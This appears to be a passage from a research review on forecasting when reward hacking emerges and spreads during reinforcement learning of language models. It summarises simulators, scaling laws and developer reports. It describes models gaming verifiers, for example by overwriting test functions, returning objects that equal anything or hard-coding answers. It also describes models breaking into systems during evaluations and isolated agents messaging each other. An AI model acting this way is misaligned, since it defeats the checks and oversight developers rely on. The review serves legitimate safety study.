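4. It updates $\Delta$, smoothing the change over recent steps and scaling it by the recipe's learning rate.

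The third step models how hacking spreads between prompts. Every prompt has a "sender" vector $U$ and a "receiver" vector $V$ for each of the two behaviours. With $n$ rollouts for each of $m$ prompts, the main part of the change for behaviour $k$ on prompt $i$ is

$$b_{i,k} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_r \frac{a_r}{n}\,\big\langle V_{i,k},\,U_{r}\big\rangle,$$

where $U_r$ is the sender vector for the prompt and behaviour of rollout $r$, and the sum covers only correct and hacking rollouts. If the inner product of two vectors is large and positive, a rewarded hack on one prompt makes hacking much more likely on the other. A similar term, with its own vectors, amplifies or shrinks the changes that have already built up.

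With 992 problems, storing a separate number for each pair of prompts and behaviours would take almost four million numbers. Short vectors need far fewer, which matters because Deng and colleagues fit the rules to only ten reference runs. They choose the vectors under which the observed shares of correct and hacking rollouts at each step are most likely.

The fitted vectors also rank prompts by how strongly hacking on them spreads. For the visible-examples loophole, the top-ranked problem is to count the ways to colour a grid, and the hack returns the right answers for three particular grid sizes and 0 for everything else. Hard-coding of this kind eventually dominated training. In real runs, the redesigned prompt orders did delay hacking, but Deng and colleagues describe no run that leaves out the highest-ranked prompts.

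### How accurate the forecasts are

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same random prompt order, and forecast the median onset of the 4-billion-parameter model under eight other recipes. They then trained the larger model ten times under each recipe. For comparison, they randomly split the ten runs in half 100 times and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other.

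| Recipe for the larger model | SimHack's error | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most hack-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most hack-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
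| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The zero errors for the lower learning rate almost certainly mean that hacking did not take over. If a run never reaches onset, Deng and colleagues record its last step as the onset, so a forecast of no onset before the end counts as perfect. Excluding the lower learning rate, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs.

SimHack appears to beat real training runs because the median of five runs is noisy, while SimHack's median comes from 100 simulated runs. The evaluation runs are noisy too. If onset times are roughly normally distributed, someone who knew the true median of every recipe would still miss the median of five evaluation runs by about 17% on average, so an error of 11.3% probably includes some luck.

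SimHack also ranked the recipes well by onset. Its rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. With only eight recipes, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97.

For a developer deciding how long it is safe to train, the runs that reach onset early matter more than the median run. Deng and colleagues therefore also forecast the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset, using a loss that penalises late forecasts four times as heavily as early ones. SimHack's advantage nearly disappears on this measure, with a loss of 7.9% compared with 8.3% for the five real runs. For groups of 32, its loss is almost four times that of the real runs.

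The results for larger groups give some indirect support to the square-root effect. All the reference runs used groups of 16, so SimHack had no data on other sizes. Its formula divides each advantage by the group size, as GRPO does, so a lone hack in a group of 64 has about half the weight of one in a group of 16. The forecasts for groups of 32 and 64 were still within 20% of the real medians. This accuracy doesn't show how many rollouts the real runs needed, but a strong departure from the square-root effect would probably have produced larger errors.

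The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, as much as 2.7 runs of the larger model, and simulating another recipe takes almost no compute. But measuring the starting probabilities takes 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million rollouts. That is ten times as many as in the invented run, though without any training, and Deng and colleagues need to do it only once per starting model.

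All the scores above come from the overwriting loophole, which the reference runs had already learned to exploit. SimHack therefore forecasts how fast a known exploit spreads, not whether a run will discover an unknown one. If the starting model never hacks a prompt in 1,024 answers, the simulator gives that prompt a small fixed hacking probability instead of zero. The forecast for an exploit too rare to appear in those answers would depend on this arbitrary number.

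### Counting rewarded exploits before training

In their experiment with planted patterns that fool language-model judges, Lyu and colleagues also tried to predict when exploitation begins. They multiplied how often the model produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it, a product that had identified the first exploit in all 12 main runs where exploitation began. Multiplying this by the 256 rollouts in each step gives what they call the pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start of training.

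Exploitation counted as having begun once the share of wrong answers that showed the pattern and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. The step at which this happened fell almost exactly in proportion to one over the exposure. The fit across the 12 runs was

$$\ln t = 5.64 - 1.03\,\ln x,$$

where $t$ is the step and $x$ the exposure. Two rewarded exploits per step give onset at about step 138, and four per step at about step 67. This is the $1/p$ law, which also fits the rarest words in Prime Intellect's keyword experiment. The winning patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before onset, so exploitation seems to need a roughly fixed number of rewards rather than a fixed number of steps.

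A preliminary check supports this. Lyu and colleagues built an artificial judge that accepts any answer that lacks the usual box around the final result. The model began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples, an average of two per step. The number would probably change with the learning rate, which was 0.000001 in these runs, and with the group size, which was 8.

At the other extreme, the run without planted patterns produced only 5 matching answers in 76,800 samples. Even if the judge had accepted all five, collecting 300 at that rate would take 18,000 steps, or 4.6 million rollouts. A clean run of 300 steps is therefore weak evidence that a run sixty times as long would stay clean. However, the patterns might never become common if honest training made them rarer in the meantime. Lyu and colleagues saw planted patterns fade when the judge did not accept them.

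In each of the six runs with only two planted patterns, the pattern with the higher exposure won. A predicted onset was also recorded before training for each of these runs, and the actual onset always fell within the predicted 90% window.

| Exposure of the winner | Predicted onset | 90% window | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23 | step 84 | 45–158 | step 60 |
| 3.33 | step 82 | 44–153 | step 60 |
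| 3.37 | step 81 | 43–151 | step 50 |
| 3.66 | step 74 | 40–139 | step 50 |
| 4.33 | step 62 | 33–117 | step 40 |
| 4.55 | step 59 | 32–111 | step 40 |

The windows are wide, with the upper end about 3.5 times the lower, and all six onsets came earlier than predicted. The winners collected rewards at 2.1 to 3.4 times their initial exposure, compared with 1.2 to 2.6 times in the main runs. Exposure describes only the starting model, so it does not reflect how quickly reinforcement makes the pattern more common.

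Exposure also leaves out how much each reward is worth. Some patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 never spread on easy problems, where the judges accepted most answers and a rewarded exploit got about 0.75 units of advantage. On hard problems it got nearly 2. Lyu and colleagues therefore tested a score that replaces the acceptance rate with the expected advantage:

$$\hat p\;\frac{\text{FPR}-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}.$$

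Here $\hat p$ is how often the model produces the pattern, FPR is how often the judge accepts it, and $q_0$ is the share of all answers from the starting model that the judge accepts. A pattern that the judge accepts less often than an average answer gets a negative score. Lyu and colleagues found that the probability of a randomly chosen exploited pattern scoring higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one was 0.993 for the new score and 0.974 for exposure.

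In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern that had become dominant. Another pattern replaced it, and onset came only 10 and 20 steps later. These models had 14 planted patterns available, so a model with a single common exploit could behave very differently.

### Doubling the length of the runs

Some runs never start reward hacking, however long they continue. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the overwriting loophole, with ten seeds per condition. Each run had 400 steps of 256 rollouts, the same size as the invented run. They varied the difficulty of the problems but not their number. Before training, the model solved 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy set.

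In these experiments, a run counts as hacking if rollouts that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones. All ten runs on the hard set met this criterion, compared with six of ten on the easy set. When hacking appeared on the easy set, it came about 70 steps later on average.

Because hacking had started late, the four clean runs might only have needed more training to begin hacking. Wong and colleagues therefore continued the easy-set runs to 800 steps, which doubled the rollouts to 204,800. Hacking rates on the test problems hardly changed for any seed, and neither did the share of problems solved.

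Honest successes can explain this, because they reduce the exploit's advantage and take probability away from it. As the model improves, it also has fewer occasions to cheat, and the exploit may become rare so quickly that further rollouts add almost nothing.

The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from four runs, none of which started hacking. If each had had a 50% chance of starting to hack in the extra 400 steps, there would still have been about a 6% chance that none did.

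Wong and colleagues also replaced the all-or-nothing reward for correct code with partial credit for each test passed. The first hacks appeared at about the same time as before, but hacking then took longer to become widespread. The first 50 hacks also received a smaller average advantage, because partly correct solutions had raised the group average. The overall delay was not statistically significant, but the results fit the view that the reward scheme changed reinforcement and did not affect discovery.

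Onset can also occur without any rewarded hack in the updates. When Wong and colleagues used a perfect detector to remove every successful hack, hacking still emerged in four of ten runs, because correct solutions that also replaced the test function continued to reinforce the behavior. A forecast based on exposure, which counts only rewarded exploits, would have predicted no onset in these runs.

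### Estimating rare exploits during training

If developers could measure an exploit's probability when it was as low as one in a billion, they could rule it out for a run of a given size. EleutherAI tried this with importance sampling on GPT-OSS 20B, a model that reasons in text before it answers. The method begins the model's reasoning with a few words that steer it towards an exploit, lets the model finish, and checks whether the result is an exploit. It then weights each exploit by how likely the model was to write those opening words on its own.

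For the weights to be useful, the openings must lead to exploits and resemble what the model would write itself. EleutherAI obtained them from a second copy of the model, which it had trained on exploits without any reasoning. This copy still reasoned in its usual style but was more inclined to cheat. Five-word openings from this copy produced an exploit in 4.1% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for those written by Claude, another language model.

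EleutherAI compared the estimates with direct counts from 64 attempts per problem, at several points during training.

| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

In the first 15 steps, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. Errors this large could badly mislead a developer. The hypothetical run would contain about 30 exploits at the rate measured at step 1, but at the estimated rate it would have only a 0.03% chance of containing at least one. The late estimates exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability and shows how noisy the weights are.

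The estimates were too low because they missed the most common routes to an exploit. All the openings led the model to think about cheating, but most early exploits did not come from such thoughts. Of the 56 exploits that EleutherAI examined at step 15, 62.5% had no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass" anywhere in the reasoning. By step 44, the share was 16.7% of 192 exploits. EleutherAI describes the early cases as looking accidental, with ordinary reasoning leading to code that happened to pass the flawed verifier. A method that searches for deliberate cheating therefore misses most exploits early in training, when a forecast would be most useful.

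The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from roughly the first 14 steps and used its slope to predict whether the model would ever exceed a 10% rate for a given kind of exploit. The slope separated all six cases that exceeded the threshold from the ten that did not. With openings from a different model family, it ranked a random case that exceeded the threshold above a random one that did not 82% of the time. With openings written by Claude, it did so 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

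This test was easy because the model that learned to exploit had trained on examples of exploits, while only two of the ten negative cases came from that model and the other eight came from models trained on other data. Differences in slope may therefore mostly reflect differences between the models.

EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning throughout, which limits how far the result applies to reinforcement learning. The training data contained exploits at every step, so the rate rose smoothly whether or not the model had ever produced one. In reinforcement learning, a rare exploit's probability may barely move for thousands of steps before it jumps. Estimates that are off by factors of 100 to 100,000 could easily hide the early doubling from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. Supervised training also has no group of competing rollouts, so EleutherAI's curves don't show how honest successes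 slow an exploit's growth.

### A proposed precursor to hacking

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, look for warning signs in what the model has learned about its verifier. They propose that reinforcement learning with a flawed reward teaches the model to judge whether a solution is correct, predict whether the verifier will accept it, and work out how to exploit any difference between the two. They call this combination of skills PRIME and argue that it develops before hacking becomes frequent.

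The researchers used GRPO to train seven open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on programming problems. The verifier had three loopholes: the model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit the program early, or add a configuration file that changes the tests. To measure the skills, the researchers scored the model's reasoning during training, asked it direct questions about a given solution, and looked for matching patterns in its internal activations. Two other language models graded the answers to the direct questions from 0 to 5.

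During training, the share of solutions that passed the flawed tests climbed to 86%. The share that passed a complete set of tests peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%. Hacking rose towards 65% over the last sixty steps. The three skills rose before hacking did, starting with judging correctness and ending with reasoning about exploits. Beigi and colleagues report that scores on the direct questions predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate did. Models that scored highly but hardly hacked at the time went on to hack often.

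A further experiment shows that the score measures a model's readiness to hack more than when hacking will start. When Beigi and colleagues trained with the complete tests as the reward, visible hacking fell but the score stayed high, and hacking returned quickly once they switched back to the flawed tests. A model can thus have a high score and never reach onset if the reward has no flaw to exploit. Removing the activation patterns for these skills reduced hacking and mostly preserved coding ability, which suggests that the skills help cause hacking.

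They also follow the model's reasoning on a single sorting task through training. At step 20, the model sorted the list honestly. At step 40, it returned an object that equals everything, and its reasoning treated this as a correct solution. At step 80, its reasoning was uncertain about whether the trick counted, and by step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. The model was earning reward from the exploit about a hundred steps before it described it as an exploit. This matches the accidental early exploits in EleutherAI's data, so PRIME may warn of widespread hacking but not of the first rewarded exploit.

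## Whether exploit discovery scales predictably with compute

SimHack and the exposure fit predict how quickly a known loophole spreads in runs of a few hundred steps. Developers at large laboratories train for much longer, on many kinds of task, and have to worry about loopholes that nobody has listed. The number of unlisted loopholes a bigger run would find depends partly on how developers use the extra compute.

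### What extra compute buys

The number of rollouts that a budget pays for is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{C}{L\,c},$$

where $C$ is the compute spent on sampling, $L$ the average number of tokens per rollout and $c$ the compute per token, which rises with the size of the model. In the sampling formula, $N$ is the number of tries. Other ways of spending compute change the chance that a try succeeds, and most of them leave less compute for tries.

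| Where the extra compute goes | Number of rollouts | Chance that a rollout contains a rewarded exploit |
|---|---|---|
| More rollouts | rises | stays the same at first |
| Longer rollouts | no increase | usually rises, because each rollout has more openings |
| More kinds of task | no increase | depends on how many of the new tasks have flaws |
| A larger model | no increase | can rise or fall |
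| A better verifier | no increase | falls |

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds the budget roughly fixed and compares ways of dividing it between model size, search, learning and feedback. It counts scoring rollouts toward the budget.

Rollouts often lengthen during training, so the same compute produces fewer of them later. In a run on Qwen3-4B described in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the median rollout grew about 7.5-fold over 460 steps, from 521 to 3,917 tokens.

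Fewer rollouts can find as many exploits if each one is longer. If a coding agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding an exploit at each tool call, a rollout with 10 calls has about a 1 in 10,000 chance, and one with 100 calls has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Discovery then depends on the total number of tool calls across all rollouts.

Some parts of a task offer more openings for exploits than others. Thaman gave models that had finished training chains of up to seven linked tasks. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth task is the first whose result the agent can't check, because the grader uses hidden data. This pattern is based on few exploits. Thaman ran five chains of each length on each of 13 models, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to about five of 65 chains.

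Adding tasks can add flaws. Suppose 1% of training environments (families of tasks, each with its own tools and verifier) have an exploitable flaw. A mix of 20 environments has an 18% chance of including at least one flawed environment, a mix of 100 has a 63% chance, and a mix of 500 has a 99% chance. These figures come from the sampling formula, with environments in place of rollouts.

A larger model leaves less compute for rollouts. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), the best model size for a given amount of training compute follows a power law. If that size grew with the square root of compute (a hypothetical exponent), a hundred times the compute would allow a model ten times as large and only ten times as many rollouts.

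Larger models may also hack less. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the hacking rate fell as models grew to 32 billion parameters. The lowest rate was 11.9%, for the largest model trained on clean data with an improved reward. Larger models probably solve more tasks honestly, so training has more honest solutions to reinforce alongside exploits. But a lower final hacking rate doesn't show that they tried exploits less often.

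### How rare an exploit published runs would find

A few publications report enough training settings to calculate the number of rollouts. Wu and Tang trained for 200 steps of 256 rollouts, or 51,200. The Qwen3-4B run used 128 prompts per step with 8 rollouts each, or about 471,000 by step 460. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made five passes over 12,519 medical prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt in each pass, or about a million. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 5.3 million.

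The largest rollout counts come from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares training objectives. One setting has 20,000 steps with a batch size of 32 and 128 rollouts per task, and a larger one has 9,000 steps with a batch size of 256. The batch size is presumably the number of tasks, since a batch of 32 rollouts couldn't hold a group of 128, so the totals are 82 million and 295 million rollouts. Outside a large laboratory, counts this high probably mean a small model or short rollouts.

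For each rollout count, the third column of the table gives the rarest exploit that a run would have a 95% chance of sampling at least once. The last column gives the rarest exploit that would spread to half of all rollouts if each find raises the exploit's log-odds by 0.05.

| Run | Rollouts | Sampled at least once | Reaches half of rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Tang | 51,200 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
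| Invented run | 102,400 | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 5,100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 471,000 | 1 in 157,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 1.0 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 270,000 |
| *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, cheaper setting | 82 million | 1 in 27 million | 1 in 4.1 million |
| *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, expensive setting | 295 million | 1 in 98 million | 1 in 15 million |

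The last column is rougher than the one before it because the true gain per find depends on the number of prompts per step and on whether the software divides rewards by the group's spread. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes training without that division, so larger groups would not have increased the expected push on a rare exploit.

The Olmo developers also replaced groups of rollouts whose rewards were all identical, as DAPO does, so multiplying steps by batch size undercounts the rollouts in such runs.

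A very long run can also weaken the KL penalty's restraint on exploits. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, when training a 32-billion-parameter variant of R1-Zero, the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty then pulls the model towards its own recent behaviour. If an exploit has grown slowly over those 400 steps, the penalty no longer pulls it back to its starting level, because the new reference model also uses it more often.

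The measured rate of a rare behavior also depends on which transcripts are counted. After four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security evaluations, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training environments and other logs, and found no further cases as severe. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million transcripts. An earlier search covered 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet. It found six of the seven runs, or about 1 in 24,000. These were break-ins during evaluations, not reward exploits learned in training, but the rate differs almost 3,000-fold depending on whether the count includes transcripts in which the model had little or no opportunity to break in.

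### Smooth laws for reward

Researchers can forecast average reward reasonably well. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), they fit a saturating curve for a fixed model and fixed training data:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the reward before training, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half the gain, and $B$ is the steepness of the curve. The curve is meant to predict the result of a large run from smaller ones.

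*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler law in which reward rises with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the data with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. Extrapolations to twice the compute were reliable in mathematics and noisier in coding and planning.

The reward in these laws is the verifier's score, so a rollout that exploits the verifier raises the reward just as a correct answer does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured reward and answer quality separately. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

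Their laws depend on how far optimisation has moved the model, which they measured as $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, and for reinforcement learning, the changes in gold score are

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

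The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and change smoothly with proxy size. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and it falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls back to its starting value at $e\approx2.7$ times that distance.

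With best-of-$n$, the number of samples determines the distance $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, because $D_{\text{KL}}$ is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. Drawing 10, 100 and 1,000 samples gives distances of about 1.2, 1.9 and 2.4. A developer who knows $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can therefore calculate how many samples are too many. Reinforcement learning has no such formula, because $d$ also depends on the learning rate, the KL penalty and the reward.

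*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) tested the idea on methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Quality rose and then fell in the same way, and the formula used for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well.

Mahmoud and colleagues observed a similar pattern in a more realistic setting, although they didn't fit the formula. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. This verifier was either weak (GPT-4o-mini) or strong (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then regraded the answers. With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the regraded reward levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step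 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

To measure how much of the recent improvement was false, they also calculated, every 25 steps, the share of criteria newly credited by the verifier that all three regraders rejected. In the medical run with the weak verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65%. When they repeated the run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, it again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger models earned higher regraded rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had likewise found that a larger policy didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one.

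This comparison uses one training run per model size. Its measure, the share of new credits that are false, rises when genuine improvement runs out, even if the number of false credits stays constant. But Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of false credits also grew during training.

Of the 53,447 false credits examined, 36.0% came from criteria with several parts that the answer only partly satisfied, 34.6% from treating unstated content as stated, and 29.4% from matching at the wrong level of detail. These proportions hardly changed during training. If the models had discovered a new trick partway through, the mix would probably have shifted. The models could exploit the weak verifier's errors from the start, and they gradually did so more as training went on.

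### Why a single exploit follows no such law

A discrete exploit can stay invisible in the average reward until shortly before it takes over. In the earlier example, an exploit takes two million rollouts to spread. After the first million, it adds at most 0.00002 to an average reward between 0 and 1. A curve fitted to those rollouts would miss the exploit, even though the reward curves in mathematics extrapolated reliably over a doubling of compute.

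The chance of discovering an exploit can keep rising even when the reward barely changes. In the Qwen3-4B run, training accuracy levelled off at 50% to 54% after about 150 steps, and training continued for another 310. An exploit with a starting probability of 1 in a million would have had a 14% chance of appearing in the first 150 steps and a 38% chance by step 460.

Lyu and colleagues' fit can predict the onset of one exploit, but only after someone has measured how often the model produces it and the verifier accepts it. No comparable law predicts how many unknown exploits a run will find. The logarithmic growth in the earlier example came from an assumption about how rare the exploits were.

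Developers could forecast the next few discoveries without that assumption. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many unseen species another expedition would find. Let $\Phi_k$ be the number of distinct exploits that appeared exactly $k$ times in $N$ rollouts. For a fixed model, the expected number of new exploits in another $N$ rollouts is

$$\Phi_1-\Phi_2+\Phi_3-\Phi_4+\cdots$$

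In the example with ten exploits per tenfold drop in probability, the expected numbers of exploits seen exactly once, twice, three times and four times are about 4.3, 2.2, 1.4 and 1.1. The alternating sum of the full series is 3.0, the number of new exploits expected from doubling the rollouts. The estimate becomes unstable beyond a doubling, so it can't be used to forecast a run ten times as long. It also requires the developer to recognise every exploit in the log, and reinforcement undermines it by making some exploits common.

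For discovery to scale predictably with compute, the rollouts must also be independent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a security evaluation. If agents did this in training, an exploit found by one could spread to others within a step, before any update. But if every rollout in a group copied the exploit, it would get no advantage. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined, each model instance worked alone.

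### Comparing models with more and less reinforcement learning

The gap in exploit rates between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the evidence easiest to read as an effect of scale. Thaman gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, whose rate was higher in all four families of tasks. Other companies' models follow the same pattern. The rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o and 6.8% to 11.8% for four models that OpenAI trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

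The lowest rates Thaman reports are too low for the stated sample sizes. Each model attempted ten instances of a six-step task in each family, so one exploit in those 60 scored steps would give a rate of 1.7%. Even if all 35 of a model's chains came from one family, one exploit would give about 1%. V3's reported rates are 0.4% to 0.8% per family. The figures may rest on more runs than the paper describes, or on a weighting that it doesn't explain. This discrepancy is too small to reverse the gap, but it makes the exact values less reliable than their reported precision implies.

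The DeepSeek comparison doesn't isolate the effect of volume, and it can't show how exploit rates grow with volume because it includes only two models. A logarithmic curve, a straight line or a sudden jump could fit both data points. Measuring exploit rates at checkpoints saved throughout R1-Zero's training would show which shape is right.

Anthropic's models complicate the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an exploit rate of 3.9%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0%. Thaman treats the older model as the more reasoning-focused one, but gives no rollout counts for either. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models on harder versions of the tasks, which have the same openings for exploits but take more work to solve honestly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose to 1.8%.

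### What developers report, and what repairs hide

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training in February after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to raise a reward for honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from an earlier checkpoint.

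By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

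Repairs make it hard to see how exploit discovery grows with compute. If developers fix a flaw soon after a model finds it, later rollouts can't find the same exploit, and the next run starts without the flaw. If they discard a stretch of training, the finished model carries no trace of the exploits found there. The hacking rate of a released model therefore reflects both discovery and repair.

The balance between discovery and repair can change abruptly even when discovery grows smoothly. Suppose staff can repair ten flaws a week. If training uncovers five or nine a week, few remain unrepaired. If it uncovers twelve, the backlog grows by two a week and passes a hundred within a year. Outside observers would see almost no hacking for a long time and then a steadily worsening problem. Anthropic's experience in the spring fits this pattern, but the company attributes the strain to how quickly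 it was adding environments, and it doesn't report how many rollouts it took to find each flaw.

Anthropic also trained an Opus-sized model on 80 real environments with known weaknesses. In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside systems, which it had never done before this training. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) treat this model as a plausible stand-in for what training without repairing such weaknesses would produce. However, the experiment doesn't show how exploit discovery scales with compute. The company chose environments that models had already hacked in a real run or that reviewers had found to be hackable, so discovery was likely from the start.

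Qi and colleagues' summary describes reward hacking as very hard to remove at very large amounts of reinforcement learning, and likely to become harder to remove as models get smarter. In its later assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. These are informed judgements from people with access to production runs, but neither source gives exploit counts at different rollout volumes. Volume, model capability and the number of environments have grown together, so one company's experience can't easily separate their effects.

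### Volume, prior knowledge or flawed environments

People who disagree about what drives exploit discovery emphasise different parts of the same product. In a run of $N$ rollouts with a fixed model, the expected number of rewarded exploits is

$$N\sum_e w_e\,a_e\,r_e,$$

where $w_e$ is the share of rollouts in environment $e$, $a_e$ the chance that the model tries an exploit there, and $r_e$ the chance that the verifier accepts it. A tenfold change in any of the three has the same effect on discovery. In the cases covered so far, $N$ ranges from about 50,000 to 295 million. The chance of an attempt ranges from perhaps a tenth, in Wu and Tang's models, to about 1 in 9,200 for the answers that fool Lyu and colleagues' judges. Acceptance can be anything from never to always.

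The best evidence that volume drives exploit discovery is Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation began after a few hundred rewards. If exploits occurred at a constant rate, a run with ten times as many rollouts would collect that many rewards from an exploit ten times rarer. Deng and colleagues also found that more rollouts per prompt can make exploitation start earlier. The main evidence against a simple dependence on volume is that Wong and colleagues' four clean runs stayed clean when their length doubled.

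Other studies suggest that exploit discovery depends on what the model already knows. Khalifa and colleagues kept the amount of reinforcement learning the same and got opposite outcomes depending on whether the fine-tuning data included a small share of cheating examples. They conclude that most off-the-shelf models lack a strong prior tendency to hack. Capability, measured by model size, has weaker support as an explanation. Size made no visible difference to the rise in false credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, and larger models hacked less in the multimodal study.

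Prior knowledge can come from earlier rollouts. Wu and Tang chose models from before developers routinely used this kind of reinforcement learning, so that earlier training wouldn't influence the result. A newer model may have encountered similar loopholes in an earlier run, or learned from the outputs of a model that had. If so, more rollouts in one generation raise the next generation's starting probability of finding an exploit, and researchers who start with a recent model will attribute the effect to prior knowledge.

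The third position is that exploits come from flawed environments, since a model can't earn reward from a flaw that doesn't exist. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* supports this with four games that each contain a different weakness, such as a misleading metric or access to the reward. Models often learned to exploit these weaknesses without being told to. Thaman kept the models fixed and changed the environment, adding stricter checks, protecting files and limiting access to irrelevant data. These changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed. Because the models were already trained, the test doesn't show whether further training in the stricter environment would have uncovered subtler flaws.

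Mahmoud and colleagues come closer to testing that. Their medical runs with the weak and the strong verifier used the same prompts and settings, for up to a million rollouts each. With the weak verifier, the share of false credits rose by about 25 points. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend, so more rollouts made little difference to this kind of error. But the strong verifier still applied an incomplete list of criteria, and about 90% of the list's weight rewarded answers for including something. At the end of that run, judges who used the list preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the list the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.
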